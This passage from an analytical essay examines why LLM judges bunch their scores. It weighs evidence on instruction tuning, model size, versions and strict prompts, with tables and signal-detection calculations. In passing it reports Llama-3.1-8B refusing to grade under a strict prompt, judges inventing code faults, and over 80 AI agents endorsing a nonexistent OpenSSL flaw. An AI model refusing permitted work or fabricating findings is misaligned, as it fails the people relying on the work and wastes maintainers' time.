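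The base model caught one fewer weak proposal than the tuned model, but it should have caught many more if tuning were the main reason for the tuned model's leniency. The samples are large enough to rule out a big effect in this pair, but not a small one. If the two sets of verdicts were independent, the comparison could easily have missed a true difference of about five percentage points in the share of weak proposals caught. Ho and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the sole cause of the leniency, and suggest that the leniency begins earlier in training.

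That conclusion is reasonable for this model, but it doesn't rule out preference training as a cause of leniency in general. The tuned version had gone through several kinds of training, and one kind could have made it more lenient while another made it less so. Its base model may also have learned habits from preference-trained models, because text written by chatbots is now common on the web. The two versions might also be lenient for different reasons. A base model could favour the word "high" because of the prompt's wording, while a tuned model avoids discouraging verdicts. The base model did respond to the proposals themselves, since it rejected 19.0% of the weak ones and only 7.5% of the strong ones. The two versions responded differently to a strict prompt, so tuning had changed the judge in some way.

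A choice between "high" and "low" also can't show whether scores cluster on a ten-point scale, where a lenient judge's scores could go from spread out to clustered without a single pass becoming a fail. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* reports numerical scores from a base model with 8 billion parameters and from its tuned version. The base model gave only 0s and 10s, while the tuned version gave the same score in 95% of its judgements of stories, 82% of those in peer review and 67% of those on public comments about proposed regulations.

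This comparison is weak evidence that tuning causes bunching, because the base model couldn't grade at all. The same study also tested a base and tuned pair with 12 billion parameters each, using the mean of each score distribution instead of the written score. This base model's scores had a real spread, but on all three tasks they failed a basic validity check that the tuned model passed.

A cleaner test would start from a model that had learned to follow a rubric but had no preference training. It would train one copy on comparisons that favor the warmer review and another on comparisons that favor the more accurate one. If the explanation is right, the first copy's scores should rise, and their spread would show whether they also bunch.

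A reward model's preferences may not come only from the people who compare replies. Developers usually build reward models from language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models keep some of their base model's biases. More preference data reduced these biases, but in some reward models a clear difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. A reward model could therefore favour praise partly because its base model did.

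### Kindness and accuracy

The author of a work and whoever uses its score need different things from a review, so "helpful" and "harsh" aren't really opposites. The author needs comments that help them improve without discouraging them. Whoever uses the score, such as an editor choosing papers or a program choosing posts, needs a number that matches the quality of the work. An essay that deserves a 5 can get an encouraging review and a 5, which suits both. An 8 would please the author but mislead the editor. A 2 would mislead the editor just as much, because a lower score isn't necessarily more accurate.

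Preference training can make reviews less accurate when raters compare them by how they read and don't check the scores against the work. It can also push a model towards criticism, as it did with CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find errors in ChatGPT's answers. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes how contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and then ranked critiques of the altered code, so a critique that caught the bug had a good chance of ranking well.

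The risk there was that the critic would invent faults. Longer critiques were more likely to include nitpicks and bugs that didn't exist, even though OpenAI had told the contractors to favour accurate critiques without nitpicks. Raters who don't check every reported bug may mistake a long list for a thorough review, just as they may mistake praise for a fair review if they don't check the work.

Newer models still invent faults, even without special training as critics. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models frequently judged correct code to have failed its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts could make this worse. *HalluJudge* (2026), a study using software projects at Atlassian, treats review comments with no basis in the code as common enough to need an automatic detector. These errors are the opposite of those in SoundnessBench, where models approved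 weak plans. Part of the reason may be that a model can always look for one more case where code might fail, whereas a research plan can sound convincing as long as nothing in it is obviously wrong, though neither code-review study tests this.

Invented faults can burden the people who have to check them. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reported security flaws after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below 5%. The paper also describes more than 80 AI agents reviewing a report of a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. All of them endorsed the report, including those assigned to attack it, but the flaw didn't exist. By endorsing it, the agents judged the report too generously and OpenSSL's code too harshly.

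## Does a larger or more capable judge spread its scores?

Easton bases his claim that a bigger model doesn't move the cluster on one comparison. He saw the same cluster with a smaller Qwen model as with his 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 judge. The two models come from different generations, so a difference in training may have hidden an effect of size. He also gives no table of the smaller model's scores, which may have bunched somewhat more or less than the larger model's.

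People also use "bigger" to mean several different things. Parameter count is the number of adjustable values that training sets in a model. Capability is how well the model does on tasks, which depends on training as well as size. A new version is a later release in the same product line, and it may be larger or smaller than the old one. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. Even parameter count is ambiguous, because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters but uses 22 billion for each token.

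A more capable judge should spread its scores more, because it assesses quality with less noise and so has less reason to guess near the average. Even a perfectly accurate judge would give some outputs the same score.

### Larger models with tighter clusters

The clearest evidence that using a larger judge does not fix score bunching comes from research-level mathematics. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) used 70 problems written by university faculty. Each problem had one expert's solution and nine LLM-written solutions, four correct and five wrong. Four judges graded the solutions from 1 to 10 without seeing the right answer. The rubric reserved 10 for a completely correct and rigorous solution and gave 1 or 2 to a largely incorrect one.

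Both sizes of GPT-OSS, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI has published, used much of the scale. Qwen3-30B's scores piled up near 10, and those of Qwen3-235B did so even more. Half of the solutions were wrong, so the cluster can't reflect their real quality. Son and colleagues show the scores only as histograms, without a modal share, but they do report how well each judge ordered the solutions:

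| Judge | Where its scores fell | AUROC | Top-ranked solution was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | Mostly near 10 | 0.658 | 61.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | Even more heavily near 10 | 0.695 | 62.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Across much of the scale | 0.690 | 72.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Across much of the scale | 0.714 | 67.2% |

The larger Qwen model bunched its scores more but still ordered the solutions slightly better. This is possible partly because each judge scored every solution 64 times. Suppose one solution gets a 10 in 60 of the 64 runs and another gets a 10 in 50, and both get a 9 otherwise. Their averages are 9.94 and 9.78, but a single run of each would tie about 75% of the time. Someone who scores each output once, as Easton did, would probably lose much of the larger model's advantage.

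The differences in AUROC are small for a set of 70 problems, and the larger GPT-OSS model was worse at ranking a correct solution first. The difference in spread between the two families is much clearer than any effect of model size on ranking.

Yes-or-no verdicts can bunch too, and the effect of size is easier to measure with them. Ho and colleagues ran several sizes of Qwen3.5 on the SoundnessBench research proposals, using the ordinary prompt. The table shows their results, along with those for two other pairs of models. The last column, calculated from the other figures, is the share of all proposals that the judge rated high. Based on the reviewers' labels, that share is 58%.

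| Judge | Weak proposals passed | Strong proposals passed | Difference (points) | All proposals passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 69.0% | 71.8% | 2.8 | 71% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 80.8% | 92.8% | 12.0 | 88% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4% | 90.6% | 17.2 | 83% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 49.3% | 76.6% | 27.3 | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 39.2 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 32.0 | 81% |
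| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 25.4 | 87% |

From 2B to 35B, Qwen3.5 became more lenient and its verdicts bunched more, with "high" rising from 71% to 88% of verdicts. It also got better at distinguishing strong proposals from weak ones. The 2B model passed the strong ones only 2.8 points more often, a difference small enough to be chance. Its verdicts varied more than the 35B model's, but the variation was mostly noise, so a wider spread from a small judge can simply reflect random scoring.

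The increase in leniency didn't continue to 122B, and it isn't a general rule. GPT-5.4 was stricter than GPT-5.4-mini and separated the proposals better. Size may not be the only difference, because Ho and colleagues class only the full model as a reasoning model. Opus was more lenient than Sonnet and separated the proposals less well. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its models, but Opus is the more expensive line.

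Lyu and Thompson's audit of job tasks shows even more clearly that a larger judge doesn't always spread its scores more. Llama-3.3-70B gave nearly every response an 8, while Qwen3.5-9B, which has about an eighth as many parameters, placed nearly equal numbers of responses on either side of the pass mark.

### Where size improves the order

Larger judges do better in some families when answers are plainly right or wrong. Kim and colleagues had 17 judges score GPT-5-mini's answers to 568 science and competition mathematics questions. The table has the four families that they tested at more than one size:

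| Judge | AUROC | Average for correct answers minus average for wrong ones | Scores that shifted on an unusual scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.696 | 11.2 | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.888 | 23.9 | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.916 | 79.4 | 51.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.930 | 82.9 | 16.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 31.3 | 88.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.879 | 40.6 | 72.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.879 | 33.9 | 51.6% |
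| Qwen3-8B | 0.841 | 48.9 | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.848 | 45.5 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.841 | 37.8 | 21.0% |

(The judges scored from 0 to 5, and Kim and colleagues converted the scores to a range of 0 to 100 to work out the averages. The last column is the share of scores that moved by more than a tenth of the range when the scale ran from 0.74 to 1.48 instead.)

Llama improved a great deal, but its 8B model started low. GPT-OSS started high and improved slightly. Gemma's AUROC hardly changed between 4B and 27B, and Qwen3's was the same at 8B and 32B.

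The difference between the average scores of right and wrong answers shows how far apart a judge places the two groups, which AUROC doesn't measure. Qwen3-32B ordered right and wrong answers about as well as Qwen3-8B, but its averages were 37.8 points apart instead of 48.9. Llama-3.1-70B's averages were only 23.9 points apart, compared with 44.7 for GPT-4o-mini, although their AUROCs were close (0.888 and 0.898). The difference between averages doesn't measure bunching, since scores within each group may vary a lot or a little. It does show that a judge can discriminate well while using little of the scale to separate right answers from wrong ones.

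Larger Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma models were also less sensitive to the odd scale, so they may rely less on favourite numbers. The difference was slight for Llama, though, and larger Qwen3 models were slightly more sensitive.

These results come from an easier task than Easton's. The judges received a reference answer where one existed, so they could often compare two final answers instead of assessing the work. They also had no anchors, only an instruction to consider correctness, completeness and quality. Being better at spotting wrong answers may not help a larger model decide whether a post is good or very good.

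Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested judges on tasks closer to that kind of decision. They ran Qwen3 at 1.7B, 4B, 14B and 32B on four collections with human judgements. Three collections asked which of two responses was better, and the fourth asked for a grade on a three-level scale:

| Collection | Task | Accuracy at 1.7B | Accuracy at 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
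| LLMBar | Pairs chosen to mislead a judge | 46.3% | 67.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | Pairs of chat replies | 62.5% | 68.8% |
| PandaLM | Pairs of responses on many subjects | 77.9% | 76.9% |
| Judge's Verdict | Grading one answer at a time | 59.5% | 53.0% |

After correcting for multiple comparisons, Yang and colleagues found statistically significant gains only for the step from 1.7B to 4B, and only on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. On LLMBar, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7%. The later steps could still have helped a little. Accuracy on LLMBar rose another 6 points between 4B and 32B, but Yang and colleagues tested the two steps in that range separately, which makes a gain spread across both harder to detect.

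Judge's Verdict is the most relevant collection here because it uses pointwise scoring, and accuracy on it fell with larger judges. With only 200 examples, the fall could be chance, but the result gives no evidence that larger judges do better. Better pairwise accuracy also doesn't imply less bunching. GPT-5 could usually pick the better of two replies that it had scored equally, so a judge may be able to tell which output is better and still give both an 8.

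### Are more capable judges harsher?

A more capable judge might notice more faults and so give fewer generous scores. The results in *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) fit this idea. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, wrote 420 questions in total, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. The models whose answers earned higher scores tended to give lower scores to others (r = −0.685). These earned scores are a fair guide to capability, because they correlated with accuracy on two benchmarks with known answers (0.904 and 0.873).

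With only twelve models, a standard 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.90 to −0.18, even if the models were independent. Excluding each model's scores for its own answers also pushes the correlation down. A strong model grades a slightly weaker set of answers than a weak model does, which lowers the average score it gives. A harsh model lowers every other model's score but not its own, which makes its own answers look better. If harshness and answer quality were unrelated and varied equally across the models, these exclusions alone would produce a correlation of about −0.18.

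That is well short of −0.685, and correcting the ranking for each judge's severity barely changed it. The association may well be real for this group of models, though Margalit and colleagues treat it as descriptive. It concerns where a judge's scores are centered, not how widely they spread. When a judge scored two answers to the same question, the scores tied about 35% of the time, but the researchers don't report whether the stronger judges had fewer ties.

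Results for essay grading are less consistent. Sunkavalli sorted the judges into cheap, mid-priced and premium models. On the Brazilian essays, the more expensive judges were harsher: cheap models averaged 62 points below the human scores, mid-priced models 102 and premium models 137. On the English essays the order reversed, with average shortfalls of 20%, 19% and 18% of the score range. Neither trend is strong evidence, because price is only a rough guide to capability and both premium judges were versions of Claude Opus. Together, though, they are a good reason not to assume that a more capable model will grade more harshly.

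Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, also found large differences between models, with no obvious link to capability. They had ten reasoning models decide whether 600 answers to very hard questions were correct, with the true answer in the prompt. They measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes that approved a wrong answer rather than rejected a right one. Changing only the model changed this share by an average of 23.2 percentage points.

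On 124 answers where nearly all versions of the judges agreed, Gemini 3.7 Flash's mistakes were all approvals, while those of GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, were all rejections. The two GPT models share a developer, which may explain this pattern better than capability does. Gemini 3.7 Flash may also have favoured the answers because another Gemini model wrote them.

The differences are smaller than the percentages suggest. The judges averaged 96.5% accuracy, so they made about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. A difference of 23 percentage points among those mistakes is about five verdicts. The result shows which way different models tend to err, but not that one model approves far more answers than another.

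Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences. No model was consistently closest to the human ratings, and a model's rank could change with the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three for sentiment on the seven-point scales but between eighth and tenth on a 0–100 scale.

### New versions of the same judge

A new version can move a judge's scores a long way while hardly changing how well it orders the outputs. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of models on the Brazilian essays, scored out of 1,000:

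| Old and new model | Old average minus human average | New average minus human average | Change | Correlation with human scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
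| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

(Rounding accounts for the one-point discrepancies.)

All five changes in severity were too large to be due to chance. Three made the judge harsher and two made it more lenient, with successive versions of Claude Sonnet moving in both directions. None of the correlations rose by more than 0.03. Sunkavalli used the models through Amazon's hosting service, so a change in the software that runs a model could have contributed.

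Whether a newer version scores more harshly or more leniently can also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much harsher than 4.5 on the Brazilian essays but slightly more lenient on average across the four English sets. On the research proposals, Gemini 3.1 Pro was stricter than 2.5 Pro. It passed 74.0% of the weak proposals instead of 86.2%, and nearly as many of the strong ones as before. It therefore separated weak proposals from strong ones better, and the improvement was larger than the essay correlations show.

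Yang and colleagues found no reliable change in accuracy between successive MiniMax versions from M2 to M2.7. None of the nine comparisons showed a difference of more than 2.2 percentage points. These results cover the location and order of scores. None of the version comparisons reports how often each judge gave its most common score, so a new version could have made the scores more or less bunched without these results showing it.

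### More reasoning before the score

Reasoning effort made almost no difference in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's tests. Raising it from low to medium changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on average and leniency by 2.3 points. Neither difference was statistically significant.

But the prompt included the true answer, so a judge may have had little left to reason about. The researchers didn't test high effort, and they didn't vary effort when the models rated sentiment and toxicity. Their result is good evidence that a judge can check answers against a key with little reasoning, but it is weak evidence about grading posts or essays. It can't show whether more reasoning spreads scores out.

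Son and colleagues counted the tokens each judge wrote when scoring the mathematics solutions. The two Qwen models, whose scores clustered near 10, wrote about 10,400 and 12,200 tokens per evaluation. GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, whose scores spread out, wrote about 5,600 and 2,900. These are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that long reasoning doesn't guarantee a wide spread. Wang, Zhang and Choi's results give a reason to expect this, since writing an explanation tended to commit the judge to one score.

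### How far Easton's claim holds

Easton is right that a bigger judge does not reliably break up a cluster. Qwen3-235B bunched its scores even more than Qwen3-30B. But larger models ordered outputs better in several tests, and in others they became more lenient or used less of the scale, so "regardless of model size" is too strong if it means that size has no effect. Model family usually mattered more than parameter count, so trying a different family will probably help more than trying a larger model from the same one.

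A proper test of his claim would give several sizes of one model generation the same posts and rubric. People would rate the posts independently, and each judge would score every post several times, so that random variation wouldn't be mistaken for an ability to tell posts apart. The results would include the modal share (the fraction of scores at the most common value) and a measure of how closely each judge's ranking of the posts matches people's.

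A more capable judge might even have made the cluster tighter for Easton's agent. His anchor for 8 was broad, so a judge that applied it perfectly would give an 8 to every post that met it but fell short of a 9.

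## What happens when a judge is told to be strict?

Easton's third claim is that telling a judge to be strict doesn't move the cluster. He says others have tried this without success, but he names none of them. Three experiments contradict the claim as he states it, because a harsher prompt lowered the scores in each one, sometimes drastically. They give much less support to the hope behind such prompts, that a stricter judge will also be better at telling good work from bad.

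### The same judge with a harsher prompt

When a company monitors its AI product with an LLM judge, a drop in scores may mean that the product got worse or that the judge changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) aims to help companies tell which happened. To produce a realistic change in the judge, Li had Gemini 3.1 Pro score about 1,500 chat replies and 1,500 summaries under two prompts, using whole numbers from 0 to 4.

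The first prompt already called the model "a strict evaluator". The second called it exacting and skeptical, and told it to reserve 4 for flawless work, penalise every error or omission it noticed, and choose the lower score whenever it was torn between two. The list of qualities to score stayed the same. Li then converted the scores to a range of 0 to 1, so one step on the judge's scale is 0.25:

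| Quality scored | Change in average | Correlation of old and new scores | Scores unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies: helpfulness | −0.152 | 0.90 | 45.0% |
| Replies: correctness | −0.120 | 0.88 | 55.1% |
| Replies: coherence | −0.092 | 0.79 | 62.9% |
| Replies: complexity | −0.043 | 0.57 | 77.5% |
| Replies: verbosity | +0.025 | 0.60 | 71.0% |
| Summaries: overall | −0.230 | 0.84 | 26.2% |
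| Summaries: coverage | −0.193 | 0.83 | 31.9% |
| Summaries: coherence | −0.134 | 0.78 | 51.0% |
| Summaries: accuracy | −0.097 | 0.89 | 65.7% |

So even a judge already told to be strict could become a good deal stricter. Helpfulness scores fell by about 0.6 of a step, and overall scores for summaries fell by almost a full step. In both collections, scores for the broadest quality fell the most. Scores for complexity and verbosity hardly changed, perhaps because neither quality measures how good a reply is, so looking for flaws has little effect on them.

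With the strict prompt, 45% of the helpfulness scores stayed the same, and the rest fell by about 1.1 steps on average. This could break up a cluster, because two replies that both had a 3 might now have a 3 and a 2. But Li doesn't report how many ties there were under either prompt, or the modal share.

The correlations also don't show that the new scores are better, because they compare the judge with itself. Both collections come with human ratings, but Li used these to detect that the judge had changed and doesn't say which prompt's scores agreed with them more closely.

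A correlation of 0.90 also allows a fair amount of reordering. When Li kept the first prompt but switched the judge to Gemini 3.5 Flash, the new helpfulness scores correlated at 0.88 with the old ones. For the overall quality of summaries, the correlation was 0.89 with the new model and 0.84 with the strict prompt. By this measure, the strict prompt reordered the outputs about as much as changing the model did. Some of the reordering is probably variation between runs, which Li doesn't report separately.

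### "Harsh but fair"

In *LLM-as-a-Judge*, Michael Overton of the University of Idaho came closer to changing only the judge's attitude. He took 400 items from a sentiment-analysis project, in which models decide whether a text is positive, neutral or negative, and had GPT-OSS-120B judge the explanations that four models had written. It used nine criteria, each with five described levels. The results seemed too generous to him, so he added three lines to the prompt and left the descriptions of the levels unchanged. The lines told the judge to act as an "extremely harsh, but fair evaluator", reminded it to respond as a harsh critic, and asked it to check at the end that it had been harsh enough.

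| Model that wrote the explanations | Coherence, before | Coherence, after | Average of nine criteria, before | Average of nine criteria, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command A | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.53 | 4.39 |
| Phi 4 | 4.87 | 4.41 | 4.55 | 4.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.84 | 4.31 | 4.52 | 4.34 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.86 | 3.63 | 4.55 | 4.30 |

An average of 4.84 means that at least 84% of the explanations got a 5, because each lower score is at least one point below 5. The first prompt had already said that evaluations "should be very critical". That result supports Easton's view, at least if the explanations differed in coherence.

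The harsher prompt broke up one cluster. Before the change, at least 86% of GPT-OSS's explanations got a 5 for coherence. Afterwards the average was 3.63, so at most 66% can have got a 5, even if all the other scores were 1s. Relevance scores barely changed. All four models averaged 5.00 before, and the lowest average afterwards was 4.99. An explanation of a text's sentiment is hard to make irrelevant, so those 5s may be correct.

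Overton reports that the harsh scores were more widely spread and takes this to mean the judge was making finer distinctions. But scores at the top of a scale have no room to vary upwards, so some widening is bound to happen when they come down. Nobody scored the explanations independently, so the extra spread could reflect real flaws, invented ones or noise.

The ranking of the four models gives some reason for doubt. Under the strict prompt, GPT-OSS, which judged its own explanations as well as the others', fell from nearly level with the top to last, almost entirely because of its coherence scores. Its explanations may have had a fault that the judge missed under the first prompt. Overton found the result odd and wasn't sure it would hold with a larger sample or another judge.

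### A stricter reviewer of research proposals

Unlike the other two experiments, SoundnessBench has a label for each item that doesn't come from the judge. Ho and colleagues gave their twelve models the same weak and strong research proposals under a second prompt, which they call aggressive. It told the model to act as "a strict ML area chair" (the senior researcher who recommends decisions at a conference), to rate a proposal low unless the evidence clearly showed rigour, and to prefer "low" if information was missing. These instructions change what the judge should do when in doubt, as well as its attitude. But the faults the prompt lists, such as missing controls and weak baselines, are mostly in the ordinary prompt too.

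With the strict prompt, approval fell on average from 74.0% to 19.9% for weak proposals and from 91.8% to 36.2% for strong ones. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5.4 had been the strictest model and the best at separating the two groups. The strict prompt made it reject all 1,099 proposals, which is the most extreme bunching possible. GPT-5.4-mini approved about one strong proposal and no weak ones.

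Under the strict prompt, approval of strong proposals was low at all six sizes of Qwen3.5 and didn't rise steadily with model size. It ranged from 1.4% for the 4B model to 32.4% for the 27B one.

The base model and its instruction-tuned version also reacted strongly. Both versions of Qwen3.5-35B had rated about 88% of the proposals high under the ordinary prompt. With the strict prompt, the base model rated 2.5% high and the tuned model 14.5%. (These shares are calculations from the published rates.) In more detail:

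| Version, with the strict prompt | Weak proposals passed | Strong proposals passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 1.3% | 3.4% |
| Instruction-tuned model | 10.7% | 17.2% |

Ho and colleagues suggest that tuning may make a model slightly less sensitive to this kind of instruction. That fits Easton's view that training makes judges resist harshness, but the resistance is small compared with how much both versions changed. If generosity were as firmly built in as he suggests, a few lines of prompt shouldn't have reversed it in the tuned model.

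### Threshold and sensitivity

Signal detection theory distinguishes a judge's threshold from its sensitivity, and a strict prompt might change either or both. Suppose a judge forms an impression of each proposal's soundness and passes the proposal if the impression is above some threshold. Impressions of weak proposals follow one bell curve, and impressions of strong ones follow another with a higher centre. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centres, in standard deviations. A judge can raise its threshold without getting any better at telling weak proposals from strong ones.

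The hit rate is the share of strong proposals that the judge passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of weak ones it passes. Write z(p) for the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If the two curves are equally wide and the threshold is λ standard deviations above the centre of the weak curve, then

- z(false-alarm rate) = −λ
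- z(hit rate) = d′ − λ

Subtracting the first line from the second removes λ and leaves the sensitivity, which is called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

With the average rates in SoundnessBench, sensitivity under the ordinary prompt is z(0.918) − z(0.740) = 1.39 − 0.64, or about 0.75. Under the strict prompt, it is z(0.362) − z(0.199) = −0.35 + 0.85, or about 0.49. The strict prompt therefore lowered sensitivity and raised the threshold λ by about 1.5 standard deviations, from −0.64 to 0.85.

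If the strict prompt had only raised the threshold, a judge that passed 19.9% of the weak proposals would still have passed about 46% of the strong ones. The models passed 36%. A higher threshold therefore accounts for most of the drop in approvals of strong proposals, but not for the remaining 10 or so percentage points.

Here is the same calculation for some of the models. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, while the pass rates and macro F1 come from Ho and colleagues. F1 for a group of proposals combines the share of the group that the judge identifies with the share of its verdicts for that group that are right. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the weak and strong groups. Each cell gives the result for the ordinary prompt first and the strict prompt second.

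| Judge | Weak passed | Strong passed | d′ | Macro F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8%, 27.8% | 97.2%, 66.4% | 1.33, 1.01 | 60.2, 69.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3%, 23.6% | 98.1%, 60.4% | 1.22, 0.98 | 54.5, 67.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8%, 5.6% | 94.8%, 18.8% | 1.30, 0.70 | 65.2, 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73.4%, 4.4% | 90.6%, 16.8% | 0.69, 0.74 | 56.4, 44.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.0%, 60.7% | 99.4%, 76.1% | 0.46, 0.44 | 38.8, 57.4 |
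| GPT-5.4 | 35.4%, 0% | 74.6%, 0% | 1.04, undefined | 69.6, 29.4 |

GPT-5.4 rejected everything under the strict prompt, so its scores don't show what it can tell apart, and it has no d′. The same is effectively true of GPT-5.4-mini. Among the other ten models, d′ fell clearly for seven and hardly changed for three, and the average fell from 0.85 to 0.64. The fall in the overall figure therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

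Llama's result is the closest to a pure change of threshold. Its d′ stayed almost the same while its macro F1 rose by nearly 19 points. It had been passing practically everything, so almost any shift towards rejection would have raised its F1.

Opus's macro F1 rose too, although its d′ fell. The strict prompt balanced its errors better but did not make it a better judge of research. With the ordinary prompt, Opus made about 329 false approvals and 18 false rejections. With the strict one, it made about 127 and 215. Total mistakes fell only from about 347 to 342, so accuracy barely changed. Macro F1 rose because it weights strong and weak proposals equally, and Opus had been very poor at identifying weak ones with the ordinary prompt.

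The choice of labels can also make a strict prompt look good. Under the strict prompt, average macro F1 fell from 54.9 to 51.1 on the full set but rose from 48.9 to 56.5 on the 327 proposals that experts judged from the plans alone. However, d′ fell on those 327 as well, from about 0.97 to 0.58. The experts were stricter than the conference reviewers. GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, and its macro F1 implies that the experts considered about 74% of these proposals unsound. The average model's accuracy rose from about 50% to 71%, but rejecting every proposal would have scored about 74%.

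A weak point in the argument from d′ is its assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption for three small models answering factual questions, using the probability each model assigned to its answer as the impression. The widths were unequal in every condition, with more variation for correct answers than for wrong ones. If strong proposals also produced more varied impressions than weak ones, a stricter threshold would raise the calculated d′, so the true loss of sensitivity would be larger than the calculated loss.

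A change of threshold alone could also account for the whole fall in the average rates, if impressions of weak proposals varied about 17% more than impressions of strong ones. For Opus, they would have to vary 28% more. Two pairs of rates per model aren't enough to settle this, but they do show that the strict prompt brought no general gain in sensitivity, which a better judge would need.

### How a higher threshold affects a cluster

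A ten-point scale has nine thresholds, one between each score and the next. If a strict prompt raises them all by a full point, a cluster at 8 becomes an equally large cluster at 7. Judge A and Judge B in the worked example at the start differ in the same way, but by a different number of points.

A smaller change can split the cluster. The uncertain judge from the shrinkage model gave 74% of outputs an 8. If every threshold rises by half a point, an 8 requires a best guess between 8 and 9 instead of between 7.5 and 8.5. About 49% of outputs then get an 8 and 49% get a 7. Tied pairs fall from 58% to 48%, and the scores still follow the order of the judge's best guesses. If the thresholds rise by another half point, the cluster re-forms at 7, with 74% of outputs.

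In this example, the strict prompt reveals a difference in the judge's assessments that rounding had hidden. But the gain depends on where the new threshold falls, and nobody can target a half point with a phrase like "be harsh".

The yes-or-no verdicts in SoundnessBench show that whether a strict prompt reduces bunching is largely luck. With the strict prompt, Opus went from rating 87% of proposals high to rating 50% high, so its verdicts stopped bunching. The same instruction moved Sonnet from rating 81% high to rating 87% low, so its verdicts bunched slightly more than before, but at the low end.

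### When a strict prompt is useful

A strict prompt makes sense when a judge is known to be too lenient and false approvals do serious harm. On the full set of proposals, the average strict judge avoided about 248 false approvals but made about 356 extra false rejections. Strictness therefore reduces total harm only if a false approval is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a false rejection.

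The strict judge stops being useful when a false approval is more than about 2.5 times as bad as a false rejection, because rejecting every proposal then does less harm. For Opus the useful range is wider, from about 1.0 to 3.3. Both limits drop when a larger share of the proposals is weak. An editor with mostly poor submissions has more use for a strict judge than one with mostly good submissions, but also has less to lose by rejecting them all.

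*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) compares neutral and strict prompts for 17 models with downloadable weights, on a real machine-learning exam with 1,038 students and two human graders. The exam is worth about 65 points, and the benchmark for human disagreement is an average difference of 5.13 points. With the neutral prompt, 11 models were off by 8 points or more on average, and with the strict prompt 10 were. Very large errors became more common with the strict prompt, with four runs off by at least 15.7 points, compared with one neutral run. Llama-3.1-8B refused to grade when the prompt was strict. The paper concludes that strictness, where it helps, works as "calibration, not robustness", meaning that it corrects the general level of the marks.

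If a judge gives numbers and the only problem is that they are too high, subtracting a point in code or raising the pass mark is more predictable than a strict prompt. Either change affects every output equally and never makes the judge refuse to answer. A strict prompt is more useful when the judge gives only a verdict, or when its scores are so close to the top of the scale that there is nothing left to adjust. In either case, the prompt needs testing on outputs known to be good as well as on bad ones. GPT-5.4's perfect record against weak proposals would have been misleading in a test that contained nothing else.

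Strict prompts can also increase ties when the judge is allowed to declare them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) describes pairwise judges that preferred answers with added citations even when the content was equivalent. Increasingly strict prompts removed this preference in commercial judges, largely by changing their verdicts to ties, the correct verdict for equivalent answers. When one answer was clearly wrong, the judges still chose correctly at least 93% of the time. However, a judge that discounts small differences may also wrongly declare a tie when both final answers are right but one has better supporting reasoning.

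### Why attitude can't replace a criterion

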